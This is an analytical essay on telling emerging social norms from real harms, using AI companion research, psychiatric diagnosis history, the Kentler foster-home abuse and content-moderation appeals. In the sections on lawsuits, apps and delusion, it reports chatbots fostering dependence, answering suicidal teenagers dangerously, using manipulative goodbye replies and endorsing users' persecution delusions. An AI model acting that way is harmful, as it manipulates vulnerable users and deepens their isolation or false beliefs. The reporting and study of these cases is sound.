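*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an early large trial run by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers gave 981 people a chatbot for four weeks and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. None of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four.

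That last result does not prove that heavy use is harmful, because Fang and colleagues assigned the type of chatbot at random but let people decide how long to talk to it. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have talked more. Everyone in the trial also had a chatbot, so the trial could not show what happens to people without one.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika or playing word games. Replika had no significant effect on their social health or relationships, and a later follow-up found the word games more habit-forming. But a trial of this size cannot reliably detect effects smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations.

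*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, run at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of an open model to make it warmer or colder. The warmer versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in a relationship, while the colder ones kept their distance. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

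| Outcome | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| **Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool** | +14.5 points out of 100 |
| **Feeling understood** | +10.3 points |
| **Sadness when conversations ended** | +6.0 points |
| **Intending to seek AI companionship in future** | +5.8 points |
| **Emotional health** | No difference |
| **Social health** | +0.04 standard deviations, not significant |

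Warmth increased attachment without making people measurably better or worse off. As the weeks passed, people found the warm versions less engaging but felt sadder about parting from them. Kirk and colleagues compare this with addiction, where people can want something more while liking it less, and they classify 23% of participants as showing this pattern.

The 23% is weaker evidence than it looks, because about a quarter of people would show this combination by chance if liking and wanting each rose or fell at random. The comparison between versions is more informative. One more person showed the combination for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, and one more for every 11 when people also discussed emotional subjects. However, the experiment used members of the general public, and people who seek out a companion may react differently.

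*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, about enough to move an average person from the 50th to the 46th percentile. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations. The two-week group also saw more people in person, but their mood and general well-being did not change significantly.

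This is the best evidence that chatbots can increase loneliness, but it provides little information about attachment because most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. Only about 3% of their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some said that without it they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. If a small increase in loneliness were enough to make a use of AI harmful, asking it for a recipe would be harmful too. The study also included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which may have excluded the most attached. Participants knew which group they were in, and more people dropped out of the one-day group, so the small effect could be partly an artefact.

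### Which comes first?

Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and that people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated after that. But they measured isolation with a single question. With a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, while chatbot use no longer predicted feeling disconnected. In *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, Hedrih (2026) quotes their warning against drawing strong conclusions from an exploratory analysis.

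For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Users who were still heavily involved with their chatbots spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. Heavy use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being a year later.

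The researchers describe this as displacement, in which time with the chatbot replaces time with other people. But less time with people could also lead to more chatbot use, and the researchers measured both in the same follow-up survey. Someone whose friends have moved away, for example, may have started talking to a chatbot in the evenings because nobody else was around. The effect through contact with people was also small. Through this route, a user who was one standard deviation more involved would have well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower. Heavy users were also less likely to return for the second survey, and the researchers could only partly correct for this.

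Loneliness seems to lead people to chatbots. Using chatbots may then make them slightly lonelier, though experiments that assigned people to companion-like chatbots for a few weeks did not detect this.

### Deaths of minors and the lawsuits

Averages can hide rare but serious harm. If nobody came to serious harm in a trial of 3,500 people, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,200. People who argue that attachment is dangerous therefore rely heavily on individual deaths as evidence.

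Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. She said he had become attached to one of its characters and withdrawn from his ordinary life. In 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had become his closest confidant and kept him from seeking help. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for minors in late 2025 and agreed to settle Garcia's case in January 2026. Futurism reported that Character.AI declared bankruptcy that October, after several lawsuits over the deaths of minors.

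A settlement or a bankruptcy does not establish what caused a death. The lawsuits also combine two complaints, that a child became attached to a chatbot and that the chatbot responded dangerously to a suicidal child. A dangerous response would be a serious failure even if the child had never used the app before. But attachment can make it worse, because a child who confides only in a chatbot has nobody to notice the danger.

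The trials by Fang, Kirk, Zhao and their colleagues studied adults, so they don't settle the question for teenagers. About a third of teenage companion users told Common Sense Media that something a companion had said or done made them uncomfortable, and the organisation advises against AI companions for anyone under 18. OpenAI announced parental controls in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). Such limits can be justified without calling attachment a disorder, just as most countries forbid selling alcohol to children without treating every adult who drinks as ill.

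### The protests over GPT-4o

When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, some describing the loss of a friend or partner, and within days the company restored the model for paying customers. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, despite renewed objections.

People grieve when a friend moves abroad, and nobody treats that as evidence that the friendship was unhealthy. Critics nevertheless took grief over losing GPT-4o as a sign of dependence. In the Elon University survey, 24% of people who used AI socially said they would miss these conversations a lot, while 36% said they would not miss them at all. Many defenders of GPT-4o were adults who said it had helped them through illness, bereavement or isolation, and they objected to strangers diagnosing them from a few posts. Some of their distress came from the company's decision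 to remove the model, much as some of the distress behind the diagnosis of "ego-dystonic homosexuality" came from hostile families and employers.

The comparison with homosexuality has limits. A gay couple is two people with their own interests, whereas a company designs the chatbot, can change it overnight and may earn more when users stay longer. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* quotes a researcher who calls AI companionship a "social snack", pleasant at the time but less than people need. Some of the behaviour users wanted back may also have been what OpenAI now counts as a fault, since clinicians found that GPT-4o gave many more undesired answers about reliance than its October replacement did.

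Neither point shows that a particular user is worse off. Without a chatbot, someone who is housebound may be alone rather than with friends.

### The precedent of gaming disorder

Psychiatrists and psychologists had a similar argument about video games. In 2018, the WHO added "gaming disorder" to ICD-11, the edition that moved gender incongruence out of the mental disorders. To be diagnosed, a person must have lost control over gaming, put it ahead of other activities and kept playing despite harmful consequences. The pattern must seriously impair the person's life, normally for at least a year, but the WHO set no limit on hours of play.

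Aarseth and colleagues opposed the proposed gaming disorder diagnosis in *Scholars' Open Debate Paper on the World Health Organization ICD-11 Gaming Disorder Proposal* (2017). They argued that the research behind it was poor and that it borrowed too many criteria from drug use and gambling. Thinking about a game all day might be a symptom by those criteria, but it might also be normal for someone with a hobby. They also feared a moral panic in which parents would send healthy children for treatment.

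Rumpf and colleagues replied in *Including gaming disorder in the ICD-11* (2018) that clinics were already seeing patients who needed help. They argued that a diagnosis would make treatment easier to obtain, and that requiring serious impairment would protect ordinary players.

Later evidence partly supports both sides. *Global prevalence of gaming disorder* (Stevens et al., 2021) combined 53 studies and estimated that about 3% of people had the disorder, or 2% when limited to studies with better samples. Even the lower figure would mean many patients, although it depends on questionnaires whose validity critics dispute. *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being* (Vuorre et al., 2022) followed nearly 39,000 players using game companies' records and found that playing time had little or no effect on well-being. Both findings can be true if a small group is in serious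 trouble and most heavy players are fine.

OpenAI's definition of emotional reliance resembles the WHO's definition of gaming disorder, because both depend on what a person is giving up. A clinician can find this out by asking about the past year and perhaps talking to the family, but ChatGPT usually has only what the user types. A widow who chats with it every evening after visiting her sister may write much the same messages as one who has stopped answering her sister's calls, and a detector would need information about the sister to distinguish the two.

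The analogy with addiction has problems here too. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, attachment peaked with a moderately warm model and was lower with the warmest one, whereas a larger dose of a drug typically worsens dependence.

### Attachment and delusion

OpenAI puts possible signs of psychosis or mania in a separate category and estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show them. Its example is a person who believes aircraft are stealing their thoughts. Someone can love a chatbot while knowing what it is, so attachment doesn't require a false belief.

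Some beliefs about chatbots are harder to classify as normal or disordered. In the Elon University survey, 36% of people who used AI socially agreed that AI cares about their well-being. Kirk and colleagues found that a month with a warm model raised people's belief that AI is really conscious by about five points on a 100-point scale. These beliefs may be mistaken, but psychiatrists do not normally call a belief a delusion when it is widely accepted in a person's culture. A better warning sign is a belief that the person cannot question, such as a conviction that the chatbot has chosen them for a secret mission.

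Chatbots can strengthen such convictions in people who have no attachment to them. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which Claude endorsed elaborate stories of persecution, using words such as "CONFIRMED". Some users then acted on these beliefs. Advice to spend more time with friends would not correct the beliefs, and users who are fond of a chatbot but do not hold them do not need treatment for psychosis.

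## How can a new norm be told from a new harm while it is forming?

People usually have to decide about a new practice before they have good evidence. Trials of AI companions, for example, lasted a few weeks, and companies set their rules long before anyone could know how users would fare after ten years. People can still ask who the practice hurts, what causes the hurt, and whether everyone involved agreed to take part. They can also examine the classifier or the institution behind it, because they can often spot a faulty method of judging before they can prove that the judgment was wrong.

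### The DSM's clause on deviance

The American Psychiatric Association first defined mental disorder in the DSM in 1980, partly to justify removing homosexuality from the manual, according to the article *Mental Disorder*. *Definitions of “Mental Disorder” from DSM-III to DSM-5* (Vacca, Mura and colleagues, 2025) compares the six versions published up to 2022. All six distinguish a disorder from socially deviant behaviour and from a conflict between a person and society.

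*Should Behavior Harmful to Others Be a Sufficient Criterion of Mental Disorders?* quotes DSM-5, under which deviant behaviour (for example, political, religious or sexual) is not a disorder "unless the deviance or conflict results from a dysfunction in the individual".

Under this clause, a psychiatrist can't diagnose someone merely for joining a strange religion or quarrelling with the police. It would almost certainly have ruled out drapetomania, since Cartwright's only diagnostic symptom was that a person had run away. But the exception still allows many such diagnoses. Soviet psychiatrists could say that schizophrenia caused a dissident's opinions, and American psychoanalysts that a failure of development caused a man's homosexuality. Both groups thought they had found a dysfunction, so both could have obeyed the clause and kept their diagnoses.

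The main objection to the DSM's definition of disorder is that it never defines "dysfunction". Vacca and colleagues quote Troisi, who calls the definition "not only vague but also tautological", because a disorder reflects a dysfunction and a dysfunction is what makes something a disorder. So a clinician who already considers a behaviour sick can infer the dysfunction from the behaviour.

Earlier editions of the DSM gave priority to distress and disability. In DSM-5, dysfunction comes first, and disorders are only "usually associated" with distress and disability. *Mental Disorder* calls this a major change that psychiatrists barely discussed. Some critics want to make harm a requirement again, so that nobody is diagnosed simply for departing from a norm.

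A test based on the person's own distress can also miss harm, because someone can feel well while injuring somebody else. Vacca and colleagues recount that conservative religious groups raised this problem when the fourth edition of the DSM required distress or impairment for most diagnoses. The groups worried that a contented paedophile would no longer count as disordered. Psychiatrists still argue about whether harm to others should be enough for a diagnosis. A platform or a child protection office doesn't need to wait for the answer, because it has to stop the injury whether or not the person is ill.

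### Wakefield's harmful dysfunction

Jerome Wakefield, an American scholar of social work, tried to repair the definition in 1992. In his analysis, which *Defining mental disorder. Exploring the 'natural function' approach* examines, a condition is a disorder only if it meets two requirements:

- **Harm:** it hurts the person or deprives them of a benefit, by the standards of their own culture.
- **Dysfunction:** the harm comes from an internal mechanism that fails to do what natural selection designed it to do.

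*Moving towards ICD-11 and DSM-V* uses reading to illustrate the difference. An adult who never went to school and an adult with a reading disorder may both be unable to read a letter, and both may suffer for it, but only the one with the disorder has a mechanism that fails.

The analysis helps in judging attachment to AI companions. People's capacity for attachment presumably evolved because it helped them survive and raise children. When someone grows fond of a chatbot that answers kindly, that capacity may be working normally on an unusual object, as it does when people love their pets. The attachment would then be unusual, and perhaps unwise, but not a disorder.

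Wakefield's critics reply that "function" is a value judgment, because whoever names a function has already decided what a person is for. Wakefield answers that natural selection determines function, regardless of what anyone prefers. This is convincing for the heart but much less so for behaviour, since nobody knows in detail which problems most mental mechanisms evolved to solve. Even the reading example is awkward, because people began to read too recently for evolution to have produced a mechanism for it. The mechanism that fails must have evolved for something else.

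Both requirements can also be wrongly met at once while a norm is changing. A psychiatrist in 1960 could have argued that sexual desire exists for reproduction, so attraction between men was a dysfunction. He could have added that this attraction obviously harmed a man by the standards of his culture, because it would cost him his job and perhaps his family. Gay men would then have met both requirements. *What are Mental Disorders?* explains that the amount of suffering people consider pathological varies between periods and cultures. An emerging norm is a dispute about those standards. Wakefield didn't expect his analysis to settle such cases. He wrote that "analyses of concepts rarely resolve boundary disputes", because concepts are seldom precise enough.

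### Where the distress comes from

Robert Spitzer's criterion was weak because it counted distress regardless of its source. Researchers in Mexico City tried to measure the source in a field study for ICD-11. Between April and August 2014, they approached 260 transgender adults at a specialised public clinic, and 250 completed a detailed interview about their adolescence.

Of the 250, 83% remembered distress related to gender, and they rated it about 80 out of 100 on average. Nine in ten remembered problems with their family, social life, or work or school, but they typically rated these as moderate, about 5 out of 10.

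The researchers then calculated what predicted the distress and the problems. They compared social rejection and violence with signs of gender incongruence itself.

| Experience in adolescence | Odds of distress or problems, compared with people without that experience |
|---|---|
| **Social rejection** | 2.3 to 8.2 times as high, depending on the outcome |
| **Violence** | 2.0 to 4.0 times as high |
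| **Asking to be treated as a different gender** | 1.8 times as high, and only for problems at work or school |
| **Other signs of incongruence** | No significant difference |

Odds ratios sound larger than the differences in percentages behind them. If half of the people who were not rejected had been distressed, odds 8.2 times as high would mean that 89% of the rejected people were distressed, and odds 2.3 times as high would mean that 70% were.

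Because everyone in the study was transgender, the researchers could test whether distress came from the identity or from other people's hostility. A comparison with people who aren't transgender would almost certainly have shown more distress in the transgender group, but either cause could have explained it. If the identity caused the distress, people within the group who had more signs of incongruence should have suffered more, however others treated them. If hostility caused it, those who met with more hostility should have suffered more, and this is what the researchers found. The 42 people who remembered no distress are also counterexamples to the idea that distress is an inevitable part of being transgender, much as Evelyn Hooker's well-adjusted men were for homosexuality.

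The study can't establish the cause on its own. Adults recalled events from years earlier, and someone who had an unhappy adolescence may remember more rejection. Everyone came from one clinic, so people who never sought care are missing. The signs of incongruence may also have varied too little in this group to show an effect. People who now identified as men had 3.9 times the odds of distress, and rejection and violence did not account for the difference.

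Incongruence may also have had its effect through other people's reactions. *Risk factors for violence in transgender people*, a related study of 245 adults at a clinic in Mexico City, found that asking others to use a chosen name or to treat one as the gender one identifies with was among the best predictors of suffering violence. A teenager who hid their incongruence may have escaped that violence. In that case, the identity is part of the chain of causes, but other people's conduct is the part that a school or family could change.

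The result also does not mean that acceptance would remove every difficulty, since someone can want medical treatment to change their body even if everyone around them accepts them. Nearly three quarters of the participants had used such treatment, mostly hormones, and 46% of those who took hormones had started without a doctor's supervision.

### Consent, injury to others and a way out

Most decisions about a new practice concern what people do to each other. Tests of disorder don't cover this, because they concern what is wrong with a person, but three further tests do.

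A practice passes the test of consent if the people it affects have agreed to it, understood what they were agreeing to and been able to refuse. A child cannot consent to sex with an adult. A dependent adult's agreement is weak evidence of consent if they would lose their home by refusing.

Injury to third parties means harm to people who never agreed to take part, such as colleagues who breathe an office smoker's smoke. Disgust or offence alone does not count, because any majority could then forbid whatever it dislikes.

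How free people are to leave a practice depends on how much they would lose by stopping. A member of a hiking club can stop going and lose little, but someone who leaves a closed religious community may lose a house, a job and every friend on the same day. This test is especially useful for new practices because anyone can apply it without waiting for long-term results.

Adults who use AI companions generally pass the first two tests. Apps that use manipulative replies when people say goodbye do worse on the third, but a company could remove those replies and keep the companion. The tests can therefore identify one harmful feature of a practice without classifying the whole practice as harmful.

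They work badly for harm that is slow or spread thinly. In 1955, few people could have shown that an office smoker was injuring anyone. Conservatives often argue, similarly, that a change in sexual or family life may weaken an institution that many people depend on, even if nobody can name a single victim. This could be true of some practices, and checking whether each person consented would not reveal it. But people also used this argument against interracial marriage. Anyone who makes it should say what damage they expect, and by when, so that others can check.

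### Anorexia as a "lifestyle choice"

Members of "pro-ana" communities promote anorexia as a lifestyle choice. According to *Pro-Anorexia and Pro-Recovery Photo Sharing*, they exchange tips for extreme dieting and photographs meant to inspire weight loss, and they help each other keep the illness going. From outside, this can look like an emerging norm because a minority follows its own rule, most people disapprove, and members object when others call them sick.

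They also face stigma. *Loneliness and Absence in Psychopathology* quotes a person with anorexia who felt like "the loneliest person on the planet" because everyone was explaining what was wrong with them. Some people imagine the illness as a friend called Ana, who understands them and will not leave.

The Mexico City comparison would therefore show that some of the distress comes from other people. It is also useful to ask how much harm would remain if everyone approved. With eating disorders, which have a high death rate, nearly all of the physical harm would remain, because starvation damages the body, including the heart, regardless of stigma.

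Consent is doubtful too, because anorexia commonly begins in adolescence and can distort how people judge their own bodies. *ProAna Worlds* describes the original sites as heavily moderated and often password-protected. Leaving is hard because a member who wants to recover may have to give up the only people who seem to understand.

The evidence that readers are harmed is weaker. *Psychological Impact of Pro-Anorexia and Pro-Eating Disorder Websites on Adolescent Females* draws on 12 studies selected from 161 publications and links these sites to teenage girls' dissatisfaction with their appearance. But girls who already dislike their bodies may be the ones who seek them out. A platform has strong grounds to remove instructions for starving, but weaker grounds to remove every conversation among people who have the illness.

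### Helmut Kentler's foster homes

From the late 1960s, Helmut Kentler, a professor of social pedagogy at the University of Hannover, arranged for Berlin's authorities to place boys with paedophiles. Some of these men had convictions for sexual contact with minors, according to Universität Hildesheim's *Pressekonferenz zum Abschlussbericht* (2024). *Berlin authorities placed children with pedophiles* (Goldenberg, 2020) reports that the boys were homeless and that Kentler argued such men would make especially loving foster parents.

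DW's *The dark legacy of sexual liberation in Germany* (2020) describes one of these homes, where the authorities placed ten boys and youths between 1973 and 2003. Marco was nine when his foster father, Fritz H., began sexually abusing him. "Our lives have been ruined," he told DW as an adult.

Kentler was open with officials about the project. In a 1988 report he described it and expressed pride in winning the support of the responsible staff. Many Germans regarded him as a visionary. He taught that children had a right to express their sexuality, and that freeing it from repressive morals would help make the country more democratic. In the 1980s, the Green party in North Rhine-Westphalia agreed to push for legalising sex between adults and children if it was "consensual".

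These ideas spread alongside a justified reform. West Germany stopped punishing sex between adult men in 1969, but the age of consent for sex between men stayed higher than for heterosexual sex until 1994. In *Programmatik und Wirken pädosexueller Netzwerke in Berlin*, a study for Germany's inquiry into child sexual abuse, Hax and Reiß show that paedophile networks deliberately attached themselves to the campaign to decriminalise homosexuality. People in these circles ignored the interests of children and the objections of critics, including feminists.

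The two demands have to be judged separately, not by who supported them. Rejecting everything these groups supported would have kept gay men in prison, and accepting everything would have exposed children to abuse. The tests easily distinguish the two demands.

| Test | Gay men in the 1960s | Promoting anorexia | Kentler's placements |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Do the people who defend the practice feel well?** | Many did | Some say so | The men may have |
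| **Would serious harm remain if everyone approved?** | No | Yes, from starvation | Yes, to the boys |
| **Did everyone affected consent?** | Yes, between adults | Doubtful, especially for teenagers | No |
| **Does it injure anyone else?** | No | Probably some readers | Yes, the boys |
| **Can people leave?** | Yes | With difficulty | The boys could not easily |

The row about feeling well does not distinguish the cases, so distress alone is a poor test. The row about approval is especially relevant to Kentler's project, where the foster fathers, the professor and the officials all approved of the placements and the boys still suffered.

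A consent test would have identified the project as harmful only if someone had applied it strictly, because the project's defenders used the word "consensual" and people in some progressive circles took the claim seriously. A test of whether the boys were free to leave would have been harder to evade. Without any research or particular view of sexual morality, an official in 1973 could have considered what would happen to a homeless boy who refused his foster father, who provided his food and bed and with whom the youth office had placed him.

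Deferring to experts would have made things worse. *Wie weiter mit der Aufarbeitung?* (Kleinau, 2024) summarises the University of Hildesheim's final investigation into people across Germany who committed, arranged or tolerated the abuse. The investigators concluded that the reputation of universities and the Protestant church had helped protect those involved, and that nobody listened to the victims.

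### Evidence from one side only

The tests need honestly collected evidence, but the institution that judges a practice usually also collects the evidence about it. Seven signs can indicate that its judgments are unreliable. Each is a reason to review the judgment, but none proves that the practice is harmless.

One sign that a new norm is being mistaken for a harm is that all the evidence of harm comes from cases the institution had already flagged, as it did when Irving Bieber studied gay men in psychoanalysis. An auditor can check for this mistake by measuring the same outcome in a random sample of everyone who follows the practice. In the living funerals example, the training data implied that 80% of posts on the subject came from people in danger. A random sample of 200 posts would reveal the mistake, because about 10 would come from people in danger rather than 160.

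A sample that shows little harm can still miss a rare disaster, and the trials of AI companions could have missed one. People who are being harmed may also be hard to reach, because whoever is harming them controls who they talk to.

One sign of a new harm is that all the evidence of harmlessness comes from people who benefit from the practice. Kentler, for example, reported on the success of his own project in Berlin. Someone independent can check such claims by speaking privately with those who have the least power in the arrangement, who in Berlin were the boys. The Hildesheim researchers interviewed victims only decades later. Even a private interview in which a child reports no harm does not show that a practice is harmless, because he may be defending an adult he depends on. People who benefit can also be right. Gay psychiatrists benefited when the APA removed the diagnosis of homosexuality,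 and they were right that it was not a disorder.

### Objections that count as symptoms

Soviet doctors could treat a letter of complaint as a sign of illness, so patients had no way to show that the doctors were wrong. When objecting makes a person more suspect, the institution loses an important way of correcting its mistakes.

An auditor can easily check whether a classifier treats objections to a label as evidence of harm. The auditor takes posts that careful reviewers consider harmless, adds a sentence such as "This is not about self-harm, so please stop removing it", and sees whether the scores rise. Staff at an institution can write down beforehand what evidence would make them withdraw the label. If they can't think of any, their confidence gives an outsider little reason to trust the label.

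The sign does not mean that people who object are right. Many people with anorexia deny that they are ill, and their denial can be part of the illness. A doctor then needs evidence that doesn't depend on whether the patient agrees, such as weight or heart rate. Supporters of a new practice can make the same mistake as the Soviet doctors by treating every critic as a prude. The feminists who objected to the paedophile networks, for example, had noticed a real harm.

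A fourth sign is that the harm disappears when the stigma does. An auditor can compare people whose families accept the practice with those whose families reject it, as the Mexico City researchers did. If the accepted group does about as well as everyone else, the label probably describes the effects of rejection.

That comparison can mislead in two ways. Families may find it easier to accept milder cases, which would make acceptance look more helpful than it is. People may also accept a practice because its harm takes years to appear, as it did with smoking. The comparison is therefore strongest when the supposed harm should appear quickly and some participants have lived among accepting people for a long time.

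### Errors and labels that divide by group

A classifier's false positive rate can be much higher for one group than for others, as audits of moderation tools have found for short, harmless phrases about LGBT people. To measure this difference, an auditor collects posts that independent raters consider harmless, sorts them by group and compares the share of each group's posts that the classifier flags. Pairs of sentences that differ only in the name of the group make the comparison fairer.

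An auditor checking a classifier for bias has to choose the right rate to compare between groups. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of harmful posts and flags 1% of harmless ones in each of two groups, but 1% of posts are harmful in the first group and 10% in the second. Then 48% of flags are correct in the first group and 91% in the second. An auditor who compared only these percentages would conclude that the classifier is biased, although harmless posts are equally likely to be flagged in both groups.

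Unequal rates also don't show whether the classifier has learned a prejudice or one group writes more posts that are hard to judge. Equal rates can hide a mistake that all the raters share.

For that reason, it helps to look at who the annotators are. Annotators always disagree to some extent, but a split between those who know a practice and those who don't is a warning sign. Suppose that people who have been to a living funeral mark a post about one as harmful 10% of the time, and that outsiders do so 60% of the time. A platform labels each post by the majority vote of five annotators. If four of them are outsiders, 51% of the posts are labeled harmful, assuming that the annotators err independently. If all five have been to a living funeral, fewer than 1% are.

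An auditor can check whether disagreement about labels follows group lines by recording who gave which label and comparing disagreement between groups with disagreement within them. If a platform stores only the majority's label, it loses the data needed for this comparison.

But a divide between groups of annotators does not show which side is right. Members of a pro-anorexia forum would probably rate its dieting tips as harmless, and outsiders would be right to overrule them. Sometimes the people who matter most belong to neither group. If Berlin had asked foster fathers and ordinary citizens to judge Kentler's project, it would still have left out the boys.

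### Categories that keep widening

In 2016, the psychologist Nick Haslam coined the term "concept creep" for the gradual expansion of psychology's ideas of harm. Concepts such as trauma, bullying, abuse and mental disorder have spread to new kinds of behaviour and to milder cases. "Bullying", for example, once referred mainly to repeated aggression by schoolchildren against weaker peers. People now also use it for behaviour at work and online, and sometimes for a single incident.

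The widening of a category is a warning sign because a new practice can come under it without anyone deciding that the practice is harmful. Each small expansion seems reasonable compared with the one before. The Soviet health ministry's additions to its entry for latent schizophrenia likewise widened a category that was already loose.

The number of flags can rise because a category has widened or because harmful behaviour has become more common. An auditor can test for widening by applying each year's policy to the same set of old posts. If the 2020 policy flags 50 of 1,000 posts and the 2026 policy flags 140 of the same 1,000, the category has widened. The auditor can then read the newly flagged posts to see whether the new policy catches harm that people used to overlook or flags things that are merely odd.

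A dispute over the Kentler investigation shows how hard it can be to tell a new norm from a new harm. Kappeler and Struck (2024), in *Aufklärung verlangt Respekt*, accept that Kentler and two other men sexually abused minors. They object to the investigators' wider categories of a "network" and of "bystanders", people who allegedly knew of abuse and did not raise it. They say the investigators count friendships, meetings and shared workplaces as links, and that the same method could place Kappeler and Struck themselves in the network. They also cite a warning that when researchers start from a man they know to be guilty, all his acquaintances begin to look like part of a plan.

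The criticism has merit, because an accusation of that kind can ruin a reputation and needs evidence about the particular person. But Kappeler and Struck are not neutral, since they were friends with some of the people the report calls bystanders. A narrower definition that covered only the men who committed the abuse would also leave out the officials who sent boys to Fritz H., and he could not have received boys for thirty years without them.

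Some concepts of harm have widened because people finally recognised real victims. Haslam does not consider all concept creep bad, and the growing attention to child abuse shows why. When Marco first needed help, Berlin's officials applied too narrow an idea of harm to boys like him.

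## What has corrected such errors, and what could correct them in AI systems?

The American Psychiatric Association dropped its diagnosis of homosexuality after protesters won a hearing and Robert Spitzer proposed a criterion for mental disorder that homosexuality did not meet. Platforms and AI companies have more routine ways to correct mistakes, but each works only on certain kinds. An appeal can restore a post that a moderator misread, for example, but it rarely helps if the moderator correctly applied a bad rule.

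| Where the mistake arises | Example with living funerals | What could correct it |
|---|---|---|
| **The rule** | The policy treats any cheerful talk of one's own funeral as self-harm | Scheduled review, public input, and a classifier that follows the new wording at once |
| **The labels** | Annotators who have never heard of the custom mark the posts as harmful | Annotators who know the custom, and records of who disagreed |
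| **A single decision** | The policy allows the post, but a moderator removes it | Appeals and outside review |
| **The action** | The platform deletes a post when a helpline number would have been enough | Milder actions |
| **Missing evidence** | Nobody checks the posts whose authors never complain | Random human review |

### Appeals to the platform

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms, gives users the right to challenge decisions about their posts and accounts, including by complaining to the platform itself. Platforms have reversed almost 50 million (30%) of the 165 million decisions that users appealed this way, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

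The share of all decisions that were wrong may be lower than 30%, because people are more likely to appeal a decision they think is mistaken. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. If 30% of the people whose posts were wrongly removed appeal and 5% of the others do, the platform receives 75 appeals, 30 of them justified. If it judged every appeal correctly, it would reverse 40% of the appealed removals, although only 10% of all removals were wrong. The other 70 wrongly removed posts would stay offline because their authors never appealed.

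The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) forbids platforms from deciding complaints by automated means alone. The European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026) contains a question to the Commission about how it enforces this ban. The ban makes sense because a second program trained on the same labels would probably repeat the first one's mistake, though a person who applies the same outdated rule can repeat it too.

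### Outside dispute bodies

Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) counts eleven such bodies. All are currently free for users, and the platform pays even if it wins. Platforms must engage with the bodies in good faith but don't have to follow their decisions.

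One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, received 43,000 disputes between October 2025 and September 2026. It overturned the platform's decision in 74% of the cases it could review, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). The previous figure, for the year to March 2026, was 59%.

Many of the disputes come from people who want a post taken down, so the increase does not show that platforms are removing more harmless posts. Irish Legal News' *Appeals Centre Report shows social media platforms failing to remove fraud* reports that Appeals Centre Europe reviewed more than 1,000 suspected scams that platforms had left up and found that 86% broke the platforms' rules. The centre's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives separate figures for posts wrongly removed and posts wrongly left up in the year to March 2026.

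| What the user disputed | Cases reviewed | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| **Removed posts, all subjects** | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| **Posts removed as hate speech** | 77 | 45% |
| **Posts removed as suicide or self-harm** | 18 | 56% |
| **Posts left up, all subjects** | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| **Posts left up after a report of hate speech** | 1,433 | 70% |

Both errors are common among disputed cases. On hate speech, the centre reviewed far more complaints about posts that stayed up than about posts that were removed, so an outside body does not necessarily make moderation more lenient.

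These percentages leave out the 72% of the centre's decisions in which the platform did not supply the content. In those cases, the centre decided for the user by default, without judging the post. In the latest period, the centre asked Google for more than 850 items and received two.

Platforms can also ignore a decision. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that TikTok ended up handling almost 90% of cases as User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, had recommended. Meta did so in about 13% of cases, even though the measure includes cases where User Rights agreed with the platform. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, so they have an interest in platforms taking its decisions seriously. But Appeals Centre Europe describes a similar problem. It sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from three groups that campaign against hate and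 discrimination, and knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out.

The DSA might have worked better in its original form. Sullivan and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment from 2018 and 2019 in which Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec modeled content moderation as a game. Players acting as the platform made more accurate decisions when users could take disputes to an outside body. That body's rulings were binding, and users paid a substantial fee that was refunded only if they won. The final law made the rulings non-binding and the fee optional, and competition between the bodies has since pushed the fee to zero.

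Sullivan and colleagues argue that letting users complain for free encourages more complaints rather than better ones. Their view draws on a working group of platforms, which pay for the complaints. A fee would discourage careless complaints, but it would also discourage a teenager whose harmless post was removed. The high overturn rates don't suggest that most of the reviewed complaints were frivolous.

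Appeals Centre Europe mainly checks whether a decision was consistent with the platform's policies, although it also considers human rights. This is a good way to catch a misapplied rule, but a user whose new custom breaks an outdated rule will usually lose the appeal.

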